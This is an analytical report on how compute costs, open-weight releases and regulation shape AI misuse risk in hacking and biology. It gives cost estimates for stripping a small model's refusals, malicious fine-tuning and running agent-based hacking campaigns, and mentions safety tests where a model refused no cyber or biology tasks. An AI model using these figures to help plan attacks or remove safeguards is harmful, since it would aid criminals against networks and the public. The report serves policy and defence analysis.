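The table compares this with two other biology models and DeepSeek-V3. The figure for the original Evo comes from the same formula, and EvolutionaryScale published the figure for its protein model, ESM3. The costs cover only the final training run and are calculated at $2 per GPU-hour, as if each model had used chips as efficiently as DeepSeek-V3 did.

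| Model | Training compute (operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024) | 1.3 × 10²² | $21,000 |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $3.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |

Even Evo 2 would cost only about a hundredth as much to train as the most expensive language models of 2026. The criminal group of five couldn't afford that, but it could pay for a run like the original Evo's. It might not be able to make that run work, though, since it would also need the data, the engineers and enough knowledge of biology to tell whether the model was any good.

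Most people don't need to train one of these models, because they can download one. The 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest risk category. Eight of those 13 were fully open. Epoch AI found that only about 3 per cent of the biology models it reviewed had any safeguards.

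Using biological design tools well has required expertise, but AI is starting to reduce how much is needed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that general-purpose AI agents can increasingly do some design work on their own, whereas earlier models could only explain the steps. As a result, more people can use the tools, and experts can test many more designs. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks.

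A design still has to work in the physical world. In the best-known example, researchers used Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Igiogbe describes how the team then built the most promising designs and grew them in bacteria to find out which worked. This took a skilled team and a laboratory, and the team started from a virus that biologists had studied for ninety years.

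How new the designs were is also disputed. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the work to fine-tuning a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of the same poem, and then prompting it with that poem's opening line. By that reading, the model mostly produced variations on a virus it had seen many times.

A dangerous human virus would be harder to design. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, so a user would have to supply that data and test the designs. Expertise and laboratory work therefore limit the harmful use of these models more than compute does.

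## Who would gain dangerous capability if compute became cheaper?

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls every year. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to recognise what a photograph shows with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Costs fall because new chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic for the same result. Attackers benefit, but so do the leading companies and defenders.

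### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and performance in two steps:

performance = A(H(money))

H is the number of operations a given budget buys at current chip prices, and A is the performance those operations produce with current training methods. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improving both. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders still reach new abilities first.

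They illustrate the two effects with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, who all want a model with some new ability. At first none of them can afford to train one. As costs fall, the large company trains one first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has one, the large company has a much more capable model.

The example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders spend more each year and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. The cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But some developers publish their models' weights, and then the individual doesn't have to train anything.

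Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If any model above a certain level can talk a novice through a dangerous procedure, such a model will remain just as dangerous after the leading companies have built something better, and more and more people will be able to afford to train one. Cheaper compute shortens the time between one company first discovering a dangerous capability and many others gaining it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this time a "critical period", which governments can use to prepare.

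Other dangers depend on whether the attacker is ahead of the defender. If a software company uses a better model than its attackers, it can fix flaws before they find them. The performance effect then protects people, provided that defenders have access to the better models and act in time. They don't always manage this, as GLM-5.3's attacks on copies of Firefox that had not yet been updated showed. In biology, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

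### Do small budgets catch up in the end?

The leaders' advantage may also shrink by itself. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who each start with $1,000. One spends that amount on every new model, while the other spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

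loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the number of operations, adjusted for better methods. No model's loss can fall below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

With these numbers, the gap grows for about 3.3 years, until the smaller developer's loss is 2.12 and the larger developer's is 1.92. It then shrinks, and after ten years the losses are 1.80 and 1.71. By then the larger developer is spending over $300 million on a model, while the smaller one is still spending $1,000.

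Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability, so it is unclear how much a difference of 0.09 would matter. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. The researchers are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, since a model that learns by practising is no longer just imitating human text. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models with similar prices per token, the best were catching up with the overall leader on a test of general knowledge, but there was no clear trend among models of similar size.

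*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that whether the gap disappears depends on the measure. The paper proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, it generally disappears only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

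Suppose a cheap model fails at 1 per cent of steps and an expensive one at 0.1 per cent. On a single step, their success rates of 99 and 99.9 per cent are almost the same. But if a task has many steps and one failure ruins it, the longest task a model can complete half the time has about 0.69 ÷ (error rate) steps, which is 69 for the cheap model and 690 for the expensive one. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the difference on a single step almost vanishes, but the expensive model can still complete tasks ten times as long as the cheap one can.

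Fogelson and colleagues apply this to misuse. Reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through key steps of a weapons project may require only a fixed level of ability, which small developers could eventually reach. But actors with more compute could stay ahead indefinitely in how many targets they can hit, how fast they can attack and how well they can adapt to active defenders, because none of these has an obvious maximum.

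The gap could take a long time to close, because it grows before it shrinks and small budgets may benefit less from better methods than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Earlier research estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, because the most important improvements help large models more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every 13 months for runs of 10¹⁸ operations, compared with eight months in the earlier research. The experiments behind these findings used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so nobody knows how well the pattern holds for larger ones.

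### How fast the cost falls

According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone planning a project therefore can't count on the price of compute falling steadily.

Training methods seem to improve much faster, but estimates vary widely. A standard 2024 estimate, which counts only pretraining, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used newer models and included later stages of training. Scher took a series of scores on a general index, found the least compute any developer had used to reach each one, and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and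 the weighted average was about 60-fold.

The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also thought tuning to the tests had exaggerated the progress but agreed that threefold was too low. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range from twofold to 200-fold.

After reviewing this and other research, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. It also shows how a single comparison can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to more than 240 million-fold in a year.

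A newcomer may not benefit from all of this progress, because some of it comes from distillation and artificial training data, which often depend on a stronger model. An early distilled language model kept 97 per cent of the original's ability and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, but its developers needed the original model to train it.

Skill also makes a large difference to how much a developer gets from its compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that, even after allowing for developer and release period, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom. Part of that difference may reflect what each model was for. Still, a newcomer with poor methods could easily waste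 far more than it would save if chip prices halved.

### What halving chip prices would change

If the cost of a given model falls by a constant factor each year, the time until someone can afford to train it is:

years = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

If a model costs $100 million and that cost falls by a factor of three each year, an actor with $1 million could afford it after ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If chip prices suddenly halved, the model would cost $50 million and the wait would be about 3.6 years, only 7.6 months shorter.

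The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The last column applies to any budget below $50 million.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $1,000 | Time saved if chip prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | Cheaper chips alone | 11.5 years | 29 years | 21 months |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range for methods | 6.6 years | 16.6 years | 12 months |
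| 3-fold | Older estimate for pretraining methods | 4.2 years | 10.5 years | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for methods | 2 years | 5 years | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | Scher's highest estimate for methods | 1.1 years | 2.8 years | 2 months |

Halving chip prices matters less the faster methods improve. The rates for methods exclude the normal yearly improvement in chips, which would shorten the waits further. If methods improve tenfold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the cost falls about 15-fold a year, and someone with $1 million waits about 20 months.

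Even at the fastest rate in the table, someone with $1 million would have to wait over 13 months before they could train a model that matches a $100 million one. Open models trail closed ones by two to seven months, so they could probably download a match sooner, for free. The cost of training would matter to them mainly if developers stopped publishing strong models, or if nobody published the kind of model they needed.

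The estimate of 7.6 months saved is also too high for a real organisation, because compute is only part of its budget. Z.ai spent $192 million of its $312 million on compute in the first half of 2025, so halving the price of compute would have cut its total spending by 31 per cent. If the total cost of a project fell threefold a year, a saving of that size would bring the project forward by four months.

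### Who could do more at half price

The next table uses the costs given earlier for each kind of project, but with chip rental and the price of using a model both halved and budgets unchanged.

| Actor | Training from scratch | Adapting a published model | Using a model as it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor, under $1,000 | No real change. The budget buys 1,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million. | Almost no change. Ending a small model's refusals costs $1 to $2 instead of $2 to $4. | Some gain. Ten long hacking attempts with Kimi K3 cost about $500 instead of $1,000. |
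| Criminal group, $50,000 to $1 million | Little change for language models. The largest budget covers about a third of DeepSeek-V3's final run. | Little change. Most useful projects are already affordable, and others lack data or a good enough base model. | Large gain. With GLM-5.2, $50,000 pays for attempts on about 2,200 networks instead of 1,100. |
| Small state, over $10 million | Some gain. It can run twice as many experiments, but a frontier model still costs far more than $10 million. | Some gain, if it has experts and data for specialised training. | Large gain. It can run 1,000 agents for ten months instead of five. |
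| Start-up, hundreds of millions | Large gain. Z.ai would have saved $96 million in six months, or could have bought twice the compute. | Some gain. It can test more ways of improving a model. | Some gain. It can serve its customers more cheaply. |

Cheaper compute helps most when someone can almost afford a project, so a lone actor gains something from cheaper hacking attempts but nothing from cheaper pretraining. Halving the price of compute would cut the research compute cost for a model like DeepSeek-V3 from between $25 million and $58 million to between $12.5 million and $29 million, which an organisation with $30 million could then afford. But that organisation could also download DeepSeek-V3, so the saving is useful mainly for a model it can't get elsewhere.

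Specialised models are the most likely example. If compute cost half as much, the final training run for the protein model ESM3 would fall from $1.8 million to about $900,000. The criminal group's largest budget would cover that, but the group would still lack the data, engineers and laboratory. A small state is more likely to have all of these, or to have private data that would make a specialised model worth training. It could already afford ESM3's final run at today's price, so cheaper compute would mainly let it experiment more.

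Cheaper compute would most directly help attackers who go after many targets, since at half the price they could make twice as many attempts for the same money. Some of those attempts would fail for other reasons, and criminals who use stolen accounts don't pay for compute anyway. Defenders could also check twice as much of their own software for the same money.

The price of using a model is already falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year, which means it halves every four to five months. An attacker who can't quite afford a capability today can therefore wait for its price to fall, even if chip prices don't change.

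### The indirect route through new open models

The lone actor gains little from cheaper compute directly, but may gain more when other people use it to train better models and publish them. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve perhaps three- to tenfold, for a combined gain of 15- to 50-fold a year. If halved prices led every developer to use twice as much compute, that would be worth roughly two to three months of progress at this pace. Open-weight models of a given ability would then arrive that much earlier, and the lone actor could get them for free.

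This is probably an overestimate for the near future, because export controls would keep Chinese developers from fully benefiting from lower prices. Developers could also spend some of the savings elsewhere. But when AI has become cheaper in the past, companies have generally used more of it. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while better methods rapidly reduced the cost of a given level of ability.

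Cheaper compute could also bring in new developers. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That much compute would cost about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold from twelve developers, including Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and Mistral, a French start-up. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above it.

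*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. However, it predicts that the number of new models each year that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute will stay at about 14 to 16, so most of the growth would come from models well behind the frontier.

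The counts don't show how much of the growth depends on the price of chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts over 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Uncertainty about chip performance per dollar affects that forecast much less than uncertainty about investment. Investors' willingness to pay for larger clusters may therefore matter more than a modest change in chip prices, although cheaper chips could also attract investment.

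The data have other gaps. Epoch AI's list covers only models that developers have announced, and when developers don't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI often has to estimate it from test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Coverage is worse for smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ operations, but only 156 were notable enough for the database behind its forecast.

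Compute is also an imperfect guide to which models attackers could use. The list of 33 includes closed models that nobody can download. It omits the downloadable DeepSeek-V3 because efficient training kept its compute to about a third of the threshold.

A new developer helps attackers only if it publishes a model better for their purposes than the ones they already have. A hundred companies publishing models a year behind the best open one would add little, except perhaps in specialised fields. One more company near the frontier could matter much more, because the lag between open and closed models depends on so few developers. Cheaper compute would help another company get that close, but the company would still have to decide whether to publish its weights.

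## What can compute controls stop, and what needs other measures?

Governments can make it harder for a company to get the compute for a strong model, and they can set conditions on publishing one. Neither measure does much about people who have already downloaded a model, because they no longer need what it restricts. Against them, governments need measures aimed at particular crimes, such as checks on who buys synthetic DNA, though these checks work only on people who still need to buy it.

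### What legal thresholds catch

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need oversight, because developers can estimate it before training and it roughly tracks ability. Under the EU's AI Act, a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations usually counts as a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can treat a model below that threshold the same way if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

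California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

The table compares these lines with some of the projects described earlier, at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour.

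| Project or legal line | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a small model's refusals | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸ | $2 to $4 |
| Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10²³ | $170,000 |
| Malicious fine-tuning on a $1 million budget | 5.9 × 10²³ | $1 million |
| EU line for becoming the provider of a modified DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million |
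| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $170 million |

In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission set this threshold in its 2025 guidelines so that most businesses could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. An attacker who spent $1 million on fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 would use only a little over half the threshold amount of compute. Even someone who exceeded the threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

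A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback threshold, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The lower threshold is about $57,000 of compute. The criminal group of five could afford to exceed it, but is unlikely to submit documentation to the Commission.

The one-third test applies only to outsiders. A developer's own later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Such training can change a model a great deal. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen no difference between them. But GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks that involve exploiting security flaws, with six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. Z.ai's model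 card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training.

California counts all the compute that went into a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A modified copy of a model above the compute threshold would therefore presumably stay above it, even if the modification took only an hour. But only developers with annual revenues over $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to BillTrack50, which summarises bills. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was below that, at $105 million.

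Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. To catch someone removing a small model's refusals, a government would have to monitor everyone who uses a single chip for an hour or two. The world's AI chips could complete more than ten million jobs of that size every hour, and nearly all such jobs are harmless.

### What chip sellers and cloud companies can see

US export controls ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,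 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

By checking its customers, a cloud company can learn who is renting its chips, how many they rent and for how long. A training run like DeepSeek-V3's is easy to notice because it takes about 1,900 chips for two months. Someone running a private copy of GLM-5.3 is much harder to notice. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory for running the model at 217 gigabytes, which two H200 chips can provide for $5.20 an hour. The cloud company can't tell from such a small order whether the customer is writing malware or ordinary software. It would have to inspect the work itself, and honest customers have good reasons not to want that.

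Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses a stolen account, and someone whose model fits on a gaming graphics card doesn't need a cloud provider.

Governments can control closed models much more directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No developer could switch off an open-weight model for all its users. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

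### How well the case for compute controls holds up

The most obvious chokepoint is the small number of companies that train strong open models. Thousands of people can adapt a published model, but they all depend on someone else to train it first. If a government slows those companies down, everyone who relies on their models has to use weaker ones for longer. Without Chinese developers, for example, the best open model in early December would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

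Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. If AI progress required only clever algorithms, anyone with a copy could run their own frontier laboratory. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai considerably improved an existing base model, but the company has far more compute and expertise than a criminal group.

Under export controls, Chinese developers have been short of chips and have stayed somewhat behind the frontier, but they still publish models within months of it, partly thanks to distillation and efficient training methods. The controls also don't restrain American companies that publish weights. Export controls can probably delay the next strong open model, but they don't affect the models people already have.

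Compute controls could also limit attacks run at scale. Running 1,000 agents on Kimi K3 would cost almost $65,000 a day, enough to rent about 1,000 chips for a day. A cloud company can notice an order of that size and ask what it is for. Attackers who pay by the token are harder to spot. A gang could attack 1,000 networks with GLM-5.2 for $46,000 and divide the work among several hosts, so that it looked like a fairly ordinary customer to each one. To catch the gang, the hosts would have to monitor what the model is doing as well as how much compute it uses.

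As critics often point out, compute controls miss people who adapt published models. They also miss most people who use a model without changing it. But they can still constrain a small state that wants to train its own model or run thousands of private agents for months, because a few rented chips aren't enough for either.

### Testing, delay and security before release

Developers have the most control over an open model before they publish it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

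Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by maliciously fine-tuning it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the company compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The last objection is slightly overstated, because METR reviewed the study, although METR had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

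Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

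The company was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It unveiled the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August because the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

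Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs while it strengthened the model's safeguards and gave security partners early access. Axios reports that, by Z.ai's own count, its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. The head start for defenders was probably worth more than the new safeguards. Z.ai admitted that it can't control how people modify the published model, but once a project fixes a bug, the update protects everyone who installs it.

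Two weeks is still very little time for that. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity, and have set no end date. A developer that starts with limited access can watch how people use the model and change its plans, but it loses that option when it publishes the weights. Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month.

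Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model is published, at least for specialised biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove harmful versions of models, which makes them harder to find, though copies remain elsewhere. Companies that host models can also screen customers' requests. Mistral has released a small model to do this, but anyone running a private copy of a model can leave the screening model out.

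All these measures fail if someone steals a closed model, because the thief doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up. The EU therefore requires developers of systemic-risk models to secure the model and the computers that hold it. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Security matters most against states, which can afford the most sophisticated thefts.

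### Which models governments review

Under a framework completed in August 2026, the US government asks developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills to submit them voluntarily for testing before release. American open-weight models are exempt, as Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

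This is the wrong way round for safety. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model when a problem emerges, whereas tests of an open model are most useful before anyone can download it. But the administration also wants to avoid slowing innovation, and Özcan and colleagues note that the US government considers advanced open-weight models strategically valuable.

Officials are more worried about Chinese open models. In November the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of these models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A disclosure rule might persuade some businesses to switch, but it would not stop criminals from using the models.

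The EU exempts developers of many open models from some documentation requirements, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. However, a model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 falls below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so it counts as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designates it individually.

China's position matters most, because its companies publish the strongest open models. Its rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, as reported by The Next Web. But in July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

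### The case for publishing anyway

Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. Researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed model's developer might not allow, and DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Start-ups, schools and governments can run open models without depending on a company that might raise its prices or change its rules. Astral Codex Ten considers this independence the most important benefit if AI becomes central to the economy.

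The economic value of open-weight models is hard to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of these models. They cite research suggesting that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software could eventually contribute about 2.2 per cent of global GDP. Both figures cover much more than AI, so they give little idea of what the world would lose if developers stopped publishing their strongest models.

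More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter in 2026 supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. However, Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If criminals can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one protects nobody and denies everyone else the benefits. This is a good argument for most releases, because most new open models are weaker than the best existing one. It is less convincing for a model that is stronger than the existing open ones. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the exploit tasks, compared with 70 for Kimi K3. Anthropic's closed Fable 5 solved 247, but people with criminal plans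 can't rely on getting its help.

The argument also allows risk to build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each looks acceptable, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

### Preparing while open models catch up

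Closed models usually reach a new ability some months before open ones, so they show early what attackers will soon be able to download. Astral Codex Ten applies this to AI systems that might turn against people, arguing that if the closed models are safe, the world has about six months to prepare before a dangerous open model arrives.

For crime, the blog relies more on political reaction, arguing that governments dislike preparing for threats but act forcefully after the first serious harm. Criminals might cause billions of dollars in damage by hacking, but governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. The blog makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. Most past attempts killed nobody, and AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and provoke a ban.

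The strongest objection, according to the blog, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody might attempt an attack in between. The blog replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments. But a ban also can't recall the model that caused the harm, so attackers would lose only its successors. This might be tolerable in hacking, where defenders can fix the flaws a model exploits, but is more worrying in biology.

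Defenders may also be too slow to use the warning. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. A lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks gives the developers of a widely used program time to find and fix many of its flaws, especially if they get early access to strong models. That lag is too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system, and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

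Companies that make DNA to order can block a step toward biological weapons that a model can't perform, by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. These checks work regardless of which model the buyer used or what they paid for compute. They are less useful against a state that can make its own DNA or buyers who find a supplier that doesn't check. But a lone novice would need to get the right materials before a model's laboratory advice was of any use.
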